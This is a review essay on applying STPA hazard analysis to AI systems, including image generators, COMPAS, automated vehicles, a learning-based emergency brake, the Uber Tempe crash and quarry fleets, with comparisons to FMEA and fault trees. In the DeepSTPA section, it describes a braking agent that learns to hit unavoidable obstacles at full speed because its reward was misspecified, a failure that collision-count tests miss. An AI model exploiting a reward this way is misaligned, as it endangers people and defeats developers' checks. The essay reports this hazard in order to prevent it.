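Suppose the model often draws nudity in response to innocent prompts about the beach. The image filter blocks these pictures, so users receive nothing and complain that the tool is broken. The product team sees the complaints but not the blocked images, so it may conclude that the model draws beaches poorly and train it on more beach photographs, which might not reduce the nudity. Both the model and the filter could look acceptable in separate tests, since the model does produce beaches and the filter does block nudity.

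For the third boundary, the researchers imagined a filmmaker who uses the tool to draw a storyboard, a set of sketches that shows a client how a video will look. Three of the nine unsafe control actions belong to the client, who may give requirements that are unclear, too restrictive, or late. Four belong to the filmmaker. The tool may block the filmmaker's prompts, the prompts may lead to dull images or have their words in the wrong order, or the filmmaker may give up after the first few attempts. In the other two, the finished video gives viewers an unclear or misleading call to action.

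These entries vary in value. A late brief from a client would cause much the same trouble if the filmmaker drew the storyboard by hand. The researchers say the client's role was missing from the literature on image generators, but that may be because the problem has little to do with image generators. The entries about the video also use the idea of control loosely, because viewers can ignore a call to action.

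When the filmmaker gives up too soon, the cause may lie outside the boundary drawn around her use of the tool. If the training data lack the words and scenes of her culture, her first prompts will produce poor images, and she may reasonably conclude that further attempts are pointless. The late message to the product team would then have contributed to a video that does not meet the client's requirements, perhaps two years later and in a different company. An analyst who examined only the filmmaker's use might have recommended a course on writing prompts and missed the gap in the training data.

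### How PHASE adapts the four steps

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon turned their experience with the image generators, the sepsis alarm and the insulin program into a guide called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). They wrote it for product managers, engineers and other staff with no training in system safety, although they recommend using it alongside Leveson and Thomas's handbook. PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA and mostly changes the advice on what to put into them.

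The guide's running example is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant in a criminal case will offend again.

**Losses and boundaries.** Analysts sort losses into three classes:

- Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury and damage to property or the environment.
- Performance-related losses occur when a system falls short of expectations or costs somebody money or reputation.
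- Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as a loss of justice, privacy or sense of identity.

Analysts find losses in the third class by consulting regulations, the people affected and published lists of algorithmic harms. For COMPAS, the losses are of justice, privacy, Northpointe's reputation and the judge's credibility. The classes serve as a checklist, and the boundaries between them are not strict. For example, loss of credibility counts as a sociotechnical (interpersonal) harm for the judge but as a performance-related loss for the physician in the sepsis case.

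Analysts then draw boundaries around processes that people can control, not around the model itself. For COMPAS, these are a judge's use of the program at trial, the preparation of the data, and the development of the model. One hazard in model development is that the developers do not understand how the model makes its predictions. PHASE includes this lack of understanding in the analysis but provides no way to reduce it.

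The same component may be a controller in one control structure diagram and the thing controlled in another, as with the sepsis alarm. Analysts can also use sideways arrows to show information passing between collaborators when neither can constrain the other. This partly answers the objection that STPA turns every relationship into command and feedback. But analysts derive unsafe control actions only from the downward arrows, so they can include a problem between collaborators only later, as a cause of an unsafe control action.

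Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found three types of unsafe control actions in their cases. Some are functional, as when an insulin pump does not release enough insulin. Others come from poor design decisions or misuse, such as a badly chosen threshold for a prompt filter. The rest come from poor communication or coordination, such as the late filtering requirements.

The types remind an analyst to look beyond malfunctions, but they sort the actions partly by cause, and Leveson and Thomas leave causes to the fourth step. The COMPAS example is also imprecise. Its unsafe control action is that the judge enters incorrect information, and the context column lists only that the judge is entering the required data. A fuller entry might be that the judge, while deciding whether to release the defendant, enters a conviction that a higher court has overturned.

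The guide suggests that two to five loss scenarios per unsafe control action are fairly easy to find. In one COMPAS scenario, the judge misunderstands which data the program needs. In another, the program returns a score with no information about the quality of the data, so the judge never discovers the mistake. An engineer might respond by making the program flag missing or contradictory entries before it gives a score.

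Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also warn that generative systems can develop new capabilities, which may amount to new control actions. Suppose an update allows an image tool to alter photographs of real people. The filmmaker can now give a command that is not in the control structure. The prompt filter checks the words but not the uploaded photograph, and the product team still believes that its filters cover everything a user can do. The analysts would have to add the command to the control structure and write a scenario based on the product team's outdated belief.

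The guide ends there. It explains that safety requirements can be technical, institutional or regulatory, but leaves writing them out of its scope. This is a significant omission in a method for people new to safety engineering, because the requirements are the part of an STPA that people can act on.

### Finding hazards outside the model

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon claim that PHASE has four benefits. The first, the ability to analyse AI at the level of the whole system, comes directly from STPA. The image-generator case is fairly good evidence for this benefit. The late requirements and the missing feedback from the image filter are both problems between teams, and an analyst who studied only the model would have found neither.

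It is less clear how much of this came from the method. The interviewers had asked the developers whom they worked with, who made the decisions and how they communicated, so some of the entries about coordination may record what the developers already knew. In that case, STPA would have organised their knowledge and connected it to harms, which is useful but different from discovering a hazard.

The researchers' test of novelty has a similar weakness. They counted a hazard as new if nobody had discussed it in published literature or media reports, but they acknowledge that companies usually keep their internal processes confidential. A problem such as a late review might be missing from the literature even though people who build image generators often complain about it.

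A company could run a better test on itself. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method assign one or two people to analyse a single threat. The company would track the cost and judge the trial by how many new loss scenarios it produced and how severe the losses were. If staff listed every hazard they knew of before the trial, the company could tell which findings were new.

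### Whose losses count

The second claimed benefit is that PHASE makes analysts account for social factors. In the 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues found social and ethical risks without altering STPA, and they took this as a sign that safety engineering could help people who work on responsible AI. But one of the researchers had opened part of the workshop by presenting a classification of social harms that several of the team had helped write, and the artists then discussed the harms of image generators under its headings. The material that went into STPA was therefore already about social harm.

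PHASE explicitly advises analysts to consult such classifications. This is sensible, given what the insulin analysis missed, but it also means that analysts find social harms partly because of the classifications.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that writing down the losses starts a discussion among stakeholders and shows that they need to agree. Agreement would be hard to reach for image generators. The six losses came from developers and from artists who had chosen to use the tools, but 99% of the 378 professional visual artists surveyed in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) disliked generative AI. Ninety per cent said it had reduced their income opportunities, and 75% said it had made their jobs or client base less secure.

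This sample leans the other way. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through the first author's social networks and told people the survey was about effects on the workplace. They acknowledge that this may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views. The percentages may not hold for artists in general, but they leave little doubt that many artists would put livelihood on the list.

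One of the six losses is efficiency, so the analysts treat a slow tool as a problem. Adding illustrators' loss of work to the list would create a conflict, because a fast, reliable tool takes work from illustrators who used to draw storyboards for filmmakers. No filter or clearer brief would remove that hazard, because the tool causes the loss by working well. STPA can include both losses, but an analyst would need some other way to decide between them. The guide's own examples of losses are just as varied, and include both a loss of venture capital and a loss of justice.

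Another complaint came from artists in the survey who had stopped using image generators when they learned that developers had trained them on artists' work without permission. Rismani and colleagues mention this concern in their introduction to the case, but their data boundary starts once the developers have identified their source datasets, so it excludes how anyone obtained the pictures. They chose the three boundaries because they could share the most information about those areas. This is a practical reason, but it meant that the grievances the analysis could reach depended on what information was available.

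Even artists who like the tools disagree with developers about what counts as harm. *Generative AI in Creative Practice* (Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh, 2024) reports that the artists in a 15-person workshop saw harm in engineers' efforts to remove glitches and in policies that limited what the models could do. The STPA covers part of this complaint, because its unsafe control actions include filters that block most of what users want to type. It does not cover the complaint about glitches, because it lists an image that fails to match its prompt as one of the three hazards at the integration boundary, and an artist may want that mismatch.

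Other analysts would start from different lists of losses. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking AI systems against ethical requirements that also draws on STPA, gives fairness, assets and reputation as examples. An analyst of image generators who listed fairness might well have asked whether the people whose pictures were used to train the model should share in the proceeds.

### Tracing harm to someone who can prevent it

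The third claim is that PHASE creates a chain of accountability, because analysts can trace each harm to a person or team with the power to reduce it. The links in an STPA allow this in principle, but the published analyses show that they are easily broken.

Rismani and colleagues define three hazards for an artist's use of the tool, but their table of unsafe control actions has columns for four. The table links the misleading call to action, which could spread misinformation, only to the undefined fourth hazard and not to the third, which is that the video spreads false and harmful information. The appendix also has two lists labelled as full, one for data processing and one for model integration. Both contain the same eight entries, all about integration, so readers can't use them to check the totals of 22 and 16.

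These are probably clerical errors, and they do not make the late-requirements scenario less plausible. But a safety team that relied on such a table to decide who should fix a problem would sometimes find no answer. Software that rejects any entry without a valid hazard would catch the first error.

A harder problem is that an executive could read the 2023 data diagram and blame the people with the least power to change the outcome. Tracing the harmful training set back through the diagram leads to the responsible-AI team, which was overloaded and sent its requirements late. The reviewers could not have prevented this by trying harder, because someone else decided how many reviewers to hire and how many launches to schedule. The diagram shows only the two teams and the filters, not whoever made those decisions.

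The remedy is to add managers to the diagram, with their control actions, such as setting budgets and launch dates. PHASE permits this, but Rismani, Dobbe and Moon say that the boundaries they drew did not focus on internal or external governance. They also acknowledge that the method needs a company willing to spend money on safety. An analyst who works for an executive may hesitate to add that executive to the diagram.

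### Keeping up with change

The evidence is thinnest for the fourth benefit, the ability to monitor hazards as a system changes. None of the three cases followed a system over time, and the 2023 researchers call their image-generator analysis a snapshot. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon explain where a change would appear in the diagram. For example, a change in how a company evaluates its model would alter the feedback between the model and its developers. Analysts could therefore record such a change, but the explanation doesn't show that they would notice it.

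Later events provide an informal check on the 2023 diagram, in which the client gives requirements to the filmmaker and only the filmmaker uses the image generator. By the time of Jiang and colleagues' survey, between October 2025 and January 2026, clients were giving artists AI-generated images that they had to work from. Some employers were pressing staff to use the tools, and software companies had built them into programs such as Photoshop, so artists could encounter them without visiting a separate website.

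The old diagram therefore lacks a line from the client to the generator. That line matters because a client's generated picture is also a requirement, and a much more specific one than a written brief. Suppose the picture includes a costume the generator invented for a real culture. The filmmaker may copy it faithfully, thinking the client chose it, while the client assumes a professional would have corrected any mistake. An analyst could easily add this scenario to a PHASE analysis. But the evidence of the new arrangement came from a survey of artists, and a company that wanted the fourth benefit would need to keep collecting such information.

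Rismani, Dobbe and Moon advise updating the analysis, especially when the control structure changes. But a model's capabilities may change while the control structure stays the same, with the same people using the same tool, so a company would do better to schedule a review for every major model update as well.

### How much depends on the analyst

The same lead author carried out the STPA in all three cases and then drafted the guide from them, so the cases are not independent trials of the method, even though they cover different kinds of AI. If the lead author tended to notice communication problems, for example, that habit would show up in every case and then in the guide's three types of unsafe control action.

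The analysts' experience also matters. Four of the 2023 researchers had practised FMEA and STPA in training programmes or in industry, but none had ten or more years in safety engineering. The developers and artists supplied information but did not take part in the analysis, so they could not correct the diagram while it was being drawn. In the COMPAS example, the judge enters the data. If in practice a probation officer fills in the form and the judge sees only the score, both loss scenarios concern the wrong person, which a conversation with court staff would have shown.

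The losses linked to a hazard can change between versions of the same case. In 2023, Rismani and colleagues linked harmful content in the training set to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation. The supplement to the 2024 paper replaces quality with diversity for the corresponding hazard and gives no reason for the change. Either set is defensible, but if a company ranked its hazards by the losses they lead to, the change could alter which hazard it fixed first.

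Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge this dependence. They write that analysts cannot avoid normative choices and simplifications, and that their own team came mainly from technical disciplines and worked entirely in the Global North. They propose that the analysis be done jointly by people from several disciplines who are trained in both PHASE and STPA, and they want industry standards for what a good analysis looks like. They tried an early draft of the guide on four graduate students and say that teaching it helped them validate and improve it. They publish no comparison of the students' analyses, so the trial is better evidence that people can learn the guide than that they would reach similar results with it.

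A team that works together can notice that its diagram leaves out a nurse or draws a judge wrongly, but it can also settle on one diagram early and stop looking for others. A company could test how much the results depend on the analyst by having two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their lists of hazards before they talk. Hazards on both lists would be less likely to reflect one team's habits. The number on only one list would give a rough estimate of how much a single team misses, and the teams could then debate whether each of those hazards was a real danger or a result of where someone had drawn the system's boundary.

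This would roughly double the cost, and few product teams would do it for a storyboard tool. A cheaper check is to show the finished diagram to someone who was not involved, such as an artist who refuses to use the tool, and ask what is missing. A long table of unsafe control actions looks thorough even if the right people did not help write it, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon warn that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design or falsely reassure outsiders.

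## Engineering applications: automated vehicles and other machines that learn

Engineers applied STPA to automated driving years before anyone tried it on an image generator. They had to fit it in with the car industry's standards, which set out their own form of hazard analysis. One of these standards, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It does not cover cars that are dangerous even when every part works as specified.

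In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) tried to cover both kinds of danger. The team, from the University of Stuttgart and the German automotive company Continental, analysed a fully automated vehicle that Continental was developing, which would never need a person to take the wheel. They identified 24 accidents (their term for losses), 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios.

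### From a missing trajectory to a safety constraint

The vehicle's planning software uses sensor data to choose a manoeuvre and calculate a trajectory, which is a timed series of points with a target position, speed, acceleration and curvature for each. A motion controller then turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, brakes and engine.

One of the 27 unsafe control actions is that the planning software does not supply a valid trajectory while the car is driving too fast on a motorway. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues combined STPA with the risk assessment in ISO 26262 as follows:

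1. The accident is a collision with an object moving ahead of the car on a motorway.
2. The hazard is that the car loses steering control because it has received a wrong torque value.
3. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Here the injuries could be fatal, cars are on motorways fairly often, and no driver can intervene. The result is level C, the second strictest of four.
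4. The safety goal is that the car must not lose steering control on a motorway.
5. The analysts trace the hazard to the missing trajectory and reverse it to get a constraint: the planning software must always provide a valid trajectory on a motorway.
6. They look for a cause. In one scenario, the car loses communication with its remote backend, and the planning software receives wrong signals.
7. This gives a further constraint: the software must receive correct data from the backend without delay.

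No engineer can guarantee that the last constraint will be met, because every wireless network has gaps. A more useful constraint would specify what the car should do when the connection drops, such as follow its last valid trajectory while slowing down and pulling over.

The total of 176 hazards is also far above the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. The steering example includes a cause, the wrong torque value, which belongs in the fourth step. Writing a separate hazard for each cause would make the list grow quickly, which may explain the high total.

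Combining STPA with ISO 26262 makes up for weaknesses in both. ISO 26262 supplies the hazard ranking that STPA lacks, and its list of driving situations helped the analysts decide what the planning software's process model had to distinguish, such as a motorway from a car park. STPA adds causes that involve no malfunction. However, the analysts gave every hazardous event the worst controllability rating because the car has no driver, so that rating does not help separate urgent hazards from minor ones.

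Abdulkhaleq and colleagues call STPA "effective and efficient", but they do not report how long the analysis took. They defer a study with Continental's safety engineers to future work.

*Application of hierarchy to STPA*, Cabosky's 2020 MIT thesis, analyses a motorway assistant that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises it. Cabosky repeated the analysis at three levels of detail, concentrating on the interface between the driver and the assistant, and reports that each level produced significant insights. This supports the advice to start with a rough diagram before the design is complete.

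### Hazards without a malfunction

A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It applies to systems that may cause harm even when nothing in them has broken. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers then try to reduce the risk from the hazardous scenarios, including those they have not yet discovered.

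In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues from the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex applied STPA to a highway pilot that drives by itself but needs a person ready to take over. Their control structure has three levels. A strategic controller sets the goal of the trip and can end it early, a tactical controller plans manoeuvres, and an operational controller follows the resulting trajectory without checking whether it is safe.

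Engineers usually begin with a list of scenarios, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a road, and testing enough cases could take billions of miles of driving. Yang and colleagues instead derive scenarios from the interactions between the car and its surroundings. They argue that this makes complete coverage possible in theory.

That moves the difficulty to modelling the surroundings, which the team leaves to a later paper. If the model doesn't include a mattress on the motorway, the analysis will not produce a scenario in which the car hits one. The results are also preliminary. The team reports 13 hazards and 24 control flows, but the count of flows omits the tactical controller, which the team considers the most critical.

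In both studies, engineers used STPA to supply material for a standard, but this does not mean that either standard requires it. *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* (Appicharla, 2025) cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman's view that UL 4600 fills gaps left by the two ISO standards because it covers the safety of the whole automated vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, appeared in 2024, after both STPA studies, so neither can show how well the method fits that standard.

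### Hazards that begin in training

The faults of a trained model may originate long before anyone installs it in a car. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed how analysts had handled this. They searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with machine learning, learning-enabled systems, or robotics and autonomous systems, and found 144 papers. Removing those that mentioned STPA only in passing left 59, and removing duplicates and papers that did not really combine the two subjects left 31.

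The 31 papers date from 2015 to 2023. Eleven concern road vehicles and five concern ships, while others cover drones, factory robots, a crane and a smart television. Seventeen modified STPA or combined it with another technique. All 31 produced safety requirements, four also produced test cases, and another four produced new system architectures.

The survey's search terms were broad enough to include papers that involve little machine learning. One is about how people operate an emergency shutdown while ships transfer liquefied gas. The survey is therefore a better guide to work on automated machines in general than to work on trained models.

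Qi and colleagues identified two gaps in the 31 papers. In 29 of them, the analysts modelled only the system in operation and left out how developers had built it. In all 31, the smallest unit in the diagram was a whole component, so none of the analysts had looked inside the machine-learning model.

They propose an extension called DeepSTPA and demonstrate it on an automatic emergency brake. A reinforcement learning agent decides when to brake. For each available action it estimates the total future reward, known as the Q value, and it usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. The analysis has five steps:

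1. **Losses.** These are damage to the car, damage to things around it, and injury to people.
2. **Control structure.** Analysts extend the usual diagram in two directions. They add the stages of development, in which people design the reward and the simulated traffic, train the agent, test it and install it. They also add the layers of the neural network, which extract features from the input and turn them into Q values.
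3. **Unsafe control actions.** A developer designs an incomplete reward or chooses the wrong training settings. In operation, the agent does not send the correct braking signal. Inside the network, a layer may process the input too coarsely, or the estimated Q values may differ from the true ones.
4. **Causal scenarios.** The Q values may be wrong because the agent generalises poorly to new situations, has explored too few alternatives, needs more training examples, or has received rewards too rarely to learn from them.
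5. **Requirements.** Developers should vary the training data, balance exploration against actions that already work, let the agent relearn from stored experiences, and add intermediate rewards.

The incomplete reward is the most useful entry. Suppose the developers want the car to avoid collisions and give a smooth ride, so they set a fixed penalty for any collision and a small one for braking. The agent learns to brake when it can still avoid an obstacle. When a collision is unavoidable, braking only adds to the penalty, so the agent learns to hit the obstacle at full speed. Testers who only count collisions will not notice, because braking would not change the count.

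DeepSTPA lets the analyst trace the missing brake command back to the person who designed the reward. A suitable requirement would be that the penalty rises with impact speed and that testers measure this speed.

Qi and colleagues write that the original STPA cannot identify such errors unless analysts model the development process. But analysts can do that without a new method, as Rismani and colleagues did for the insulin program. This half of DeepSTPA is mainly a reminder to include development in the system being analyzed.

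Modelling the network's layers is more original but less convincing. Almost any such network will misestimate some Q values, so an engineer needs to know which errors matter and in what traffic. The entry includes neither detail, and the proposed requirements are standard advice for training an agent. One of them, relearning from stored experiences, is already in the team's diagram.

Qi and colleagues also judged DeepSTPA "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA "partial", though DeepSTPA takes more time and is more complex. They based this on a comparison with another team's much smaller diagram of an emergency brake. The larger diagram was bound to yield more entries, and the comparison does not show that those extra entries would prevent accidents.

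### Bad news that never reaches the model

The Aerospace Corporation, which advises on American space programmes, included software development in an ordinary STPA. In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed software that searches the company's weekly internal reports for risks affecting several customers. One language model flags paragraphs with a negative tone. Another compares the flagged paragraphs across customers, and people review those that are at least 65% similar.

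The analysts drew 13 control structures, including one for the managers who write the reports and one for the developers who tune the model. They proposed more than 100 remedies. They count 69 scenarios linked to unsafe control actions, although the subtotals add up to 83.

One hazard is that managers leave bad news out of their reports. Suppose three managers each notice a shortage of the same rocket fuel but expect to solve it themselves, so none of them reports it. The model correctly finds no shortage in the reports, and executives conclude that supplies are fine. Retraining the model would not help. Crombie and Byrne propose guidance that emphasises reporting negative items. The number and source of those items would provide feedback on whether managers follow it.

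They also began an analysis of a planned system that would use a neural network to find faint objects in infrared images from space. The analysis was unfinished when they presented it and concentrated on technical faults in the architecture. They report one specific finding, that developers would need tools to analyse the statistics from the monitors that check the network's input and output.

### An investigation of a fatal crash

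In the Tempe crash that Dobbe discussed, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019), a report for the British motoring charity the RAC Foundation, analysed the crash with eight methods, including CAST, the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened.

Stanton found inadequate control at every level:

| Level | What was missing or inadequate |
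|---|---|
| International | There were no standards for safe vehicle automation, and Volvo, which made the car, did not prevent Uber from disabling its City Safety system, which included emergency braking |
| Federal and state government | There were no regulations on risk assessment or safe testing |
| Industry associations | There were no standards for testing automation on public roads |
| Local government | A paved central reservation looked like a pedestrian crossing, and the sign saying otherwise was small and unlit |
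| Uber | Training and procedures did not stop operators using smartphones or engineers disabling City Safety |
| The vehicle | The software misclassified the pedestrian at first, did not warn the operator, and could not use the disabled emergency brake |

Stanton concluded that the problems lay mainly in control rather than feedback. But his analysis lists missing safeguards and seldom explains why people acted as they did. He describes a further stage of CAST, a closer analysis of key people, but publishes only the annotated control structure.

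His account of the background suggests what that stage might have revealed. The engineers disabled City Safety because it could brake for obstacles that were not there, which made the ride erratic. They expected the operator to intervene in an emergency. She worked alone on an eight-hour shift and had to watch the road, monitor a display and record events on a tablet. After many uneventful miles, she may have come to trust the automation and to rely on it in the emergencies that the engineers expected her to handle.

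Stanton worked from press coverage and a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's later final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), changes parts of the account. Stanton describes the road as unlit and recommends better lighting, but according to the passages that Appicharla quotes, street lights lit the road.

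Appicharla reanalysed the final report with a different method and pointed out that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them. Operators also told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians. Part of the company therefore knew about a danger that the software was not designed to handle. This looks like a failure of feedback, and it weakens Stanton's conclusion that the problems were mainly in control.

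Appicharla also criticises the NTSB for not examining the machine learning algorithms or establishing whether gaps in the training data caused the misclassification. Most of the studies in Qi and colleagues' survey left the same part of the system unexplored.

The crash is strong evidence that conditions outside a model can contribute to a death, but weaker evidence for CAST, because other investigators also looked well beyond the operator. For example, the NTSB recommended that states require developers to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and that experts evaluate the plan before a state grants a testing permit.

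Stanton and two other human factors experts preferred AcciMap, which charts how decisions and events at different levels of society contributed to an accident. They rated it easier and quicker to use than CAST. Some of their criteria came from the work of Jens Rasmussen, who devised AcciMap, and Stanton acknowledges that its high score on those criteria was perhaps unsurprising.

### Fleets of cooperating machines

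Only one automated vehicle was involved in Tempe, but companies increasingly run fleets. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that STPA essentially suits "static monolithic systems" and works poorly for machines that cooperate. Their example is a gravel quarry where a central program, Fleet Control, directs a group of driverless haulers. A worker with a remote control can take over a single hauler, for instance to remove it for repair.

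When the worker requests control, Fleet Control commands the hauler to follow the remote. When the worker hands the hauler back, Fleet Control commands it to follow the central program again. Baumgart and Punnekkat found 15 unsafe control actions in a simplified version of this exchange. In one, a software fault or transmission error causes Fleet Control to release a hauler that nobody has requested, and the hauler may then keep moving with nobody in control.

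Their objection is that analysts examine control actions one at a time and so miss dangerous combinations. They name three problems that need further analysis:

- Machines may have inconsistent information about the state of the system.
- Each machine may be waiting for a message from another, so that none can proceed.
- A machine may be unable to reach a safe state from the state it is in.

Suppose the worker finishes a repair and returns control. Fleet Control records that it controls the hauler and sends the message, but the network drops it. The worker puts the remote down. When someone later steps into the hauler's path, Fleet Control orders it to stop, but the hauler still responds only to the remote.

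Baumgart and Punnekkat overstate the problem when they say STPA makes it "impossible" to find scenarios that involve a combination of control actions. In the fourth step, analysts consider commands that do not arrive and controllers whose model of the system is wrong, so a careful analyst could find such a scenario. But the method doesn't ensure that anyone checks every combination. If a hauler has three modes, Fleet Control has three possible records of it, and the remote is either on or off, there are 18 combinations for one hauler and more than three trillion for ten.

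The proposed remedy is to add the machines' states to the analysis and check them with a formal model such as a Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens mark the conditions that currently hold, and events move the tokens. One token might show that the hauler accepts commands from the remote, and another that Fleet Control has recorded the hauler as under its control. A program can work through the arrangements that events could produce and report any in which both conditions hold while the remote is off. An engineer could then require the worker to keep hold of the remote until the hauler confirms that it is accepting commands from Fleet Control.

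Such a program can check far more combinations than a person can, but a large fleet may still have too many, so analysts have to simplify the model. They also have to think of the events to include in it. If the model does not allow for a lost message, the program will not find the dangers that a lost message could cause.

A fleet can also cause trouble even when each vehicle behaves cautiously. In December 2025, a power cut and communication failures in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis stationary, blocking several intersections. *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) uses this event as the starting point for a forward-looking STPA. The losses it covers include congestion and blocked emergency vehicles as well as crashes.

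Pimentel and Guska identify "timid driving behavior" as an unsafe control action. For a single car, stopping at a dark traffic light and asking a remote operator for help may be sensible. If 50 cars do it at once, the operators cannot answer them all, the network slows down, and the cars wait in the intersections while an ambulance tries to get through. Pimentel and Guska list operator overload, slow communication and immobilised vehicles as separate scenarios, but here each one makes the others worse.

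Pimentel and Guska describe their attention to congestion and availability as an extension of STPA, although Leveson and Thomas already let any outcome that stakeholders want to prevent count as a loss. Their more distinctive proposal is for the cars to negotiate how to clear an intersection. So far this is only an idea, and the cars would have to negotiate over a wireless network that might be down. Pimentel and Guska therefore require fallback rules for when an expected reply does not arrive. For example, a car might wait a fixed number of seconds for an operator and then move to the kerb if its sensors show that the way is clear.

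## Comparisons with other methods, and what an analysis costs

Most of the teams described so far used only STPA, so their results do not show what another method would have found in the same system. Leveson and Thomas write that engineers have made many comparisons with fault trees, event trees, FMEA and HAZOP. They say that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or no failure. In some cases the analysts had not been told about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

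The tests described below give fairly good support to the claim that STPA adds something, but not to the claim that it misses nothing. STPA did not take less time than the other method in any of the three published tests that recorded or estimated the analysts' time.

### Comparisons by STPA's developers

In her undated slides *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson says that hundreds of comparisons have all favoured STPA, and that it was cheaper by orders of magnitude in every one that measured cost.

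One of her examples is an evaluation by the Electric Power Research Institute. Expert teams analysed the design of a nuclear plant's safety system with fault trees, event trees, FMEA, HAZOP and other methods, while two students spent two weeks on an STPA. After everyone had submitted their results, they learned that a plant with the same design had suffered a very serious event, and that only the STPA had included that scenario.

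This is a good test design because it had a known answer that the analysts had not seen. But it covered only one event, and Leveson does not report how many scenarios each team listed. A team with a very long list is more likely to include the right one.

Her other example of this kind concerns Navy escort vessels that had run into each other twice during tests. Her colleagues found scenarios that fault trees and a variant of FMEA had missed. The people responsible did not act on the findings, saying their usual method had worked for 40 years. Within two months of entering service, a vessel ran into a submarine in a scenario her colleagues had described.

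Here the analysts made their prediction before the accident, which rules out hindsight. However, Leveson chose both examples to promote her own method. To judge how reliably STPA anticipates accidents, we would also need to know about accidents that an earlier STPA had failed to list.

A comparison on a version of the Black Hawk helicopter better shows how the findings differ. The helicopter needs electricity to keep ice off its rotor blades, and an auxiliary power unit can drive a spare generator if a main one fails. The traditional analysis recorded that chafing could disable the auxiliary unit. The STPA team also considered why a crew might leave a working spare generator switched off.

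Suppose a helicopter's main generator fails in clear weather. The crew acknowledges the warning and flies on, because nothing needs the extra power yet. When the helicopter enters icing conditions an hour later, nobody thinks to start the auxiliary unit, and ice builds up on the blades. A new warning when the de-icing system runs short of power might help, but a more durable auxiliary unit would not, because nobody has started it.

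Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe two earlier comparisons with similar results. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA found every cause in the existing fault tree analysis and some others. For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, it produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. Leveson co-authored both studies. Sulaman and colleagues say they made their own comparison partly because people involved in developing STPA had carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

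### An experiment with students

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They recruited 21 engineering and computing students, most with little experience of safety analysis, and randomly assigned them to three groups of seven.

Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. Across the experiment, each technique was used once on each system. For each technique, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to find safety requirements for the software. At the end of each session, the group merged its members' findings into one list.

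Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated each list's share of all the requirements reported for that system. They also sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or wrong output, and counted how many types each list covered.

| Technique | Average share of requirements | Average share of types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
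| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Groups using STPA reported more requirements than groups using either of the other techniques, but they also took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. Compared with the FMEA groups, they reported about 36% more requirements and took about 23% longer, so they produced slightly more requirements per minute. They may have run out of time, since their average was only four minutes short of the limit.

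In a questionnaire, the students rated STPA as more applicable to the task than FMEA, but not significantly more or less applicable than fault trees. Their ratings of how easy the techniques were to use and understand did not differ significantly either. That is mildly encouraging, given that Koessler and Schuett consider complexity STPA's main limitation. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

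Although there were 21 students, each average number of requirements in the table is based on only three lists, because each group submitted one list per session. Trivial and vital requirements also count equally in these averages.

The three average shares also add up to exactly 100%, which makes them hard to interpret. If the researchers counted a requirement once for each technique that found it, the shares don't show how much the lists overlapped. If no two techniques found the same requirement, the students using STPA missed everything the others found, which would contradict Leveson and Thomas's claim. Either way, the experiment shows that STPA can produce a longer list, but not that this list includes everything the other techniques found.

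### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues compared the lists from STPA and FMEA entry by entry. They studied a car system that watches the road ahead, warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without seeing the STPA results.

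The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. According to the detailed list, FMEA missed 11 of the STPA hazards and STPA missed eight of the FMEA hazards. The published summary lists 13 hazards as common to both methods and only nine as unique to STPA. The counts differ because two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each, so 11 STPA hazards correspond to 13 FMEA hazards.

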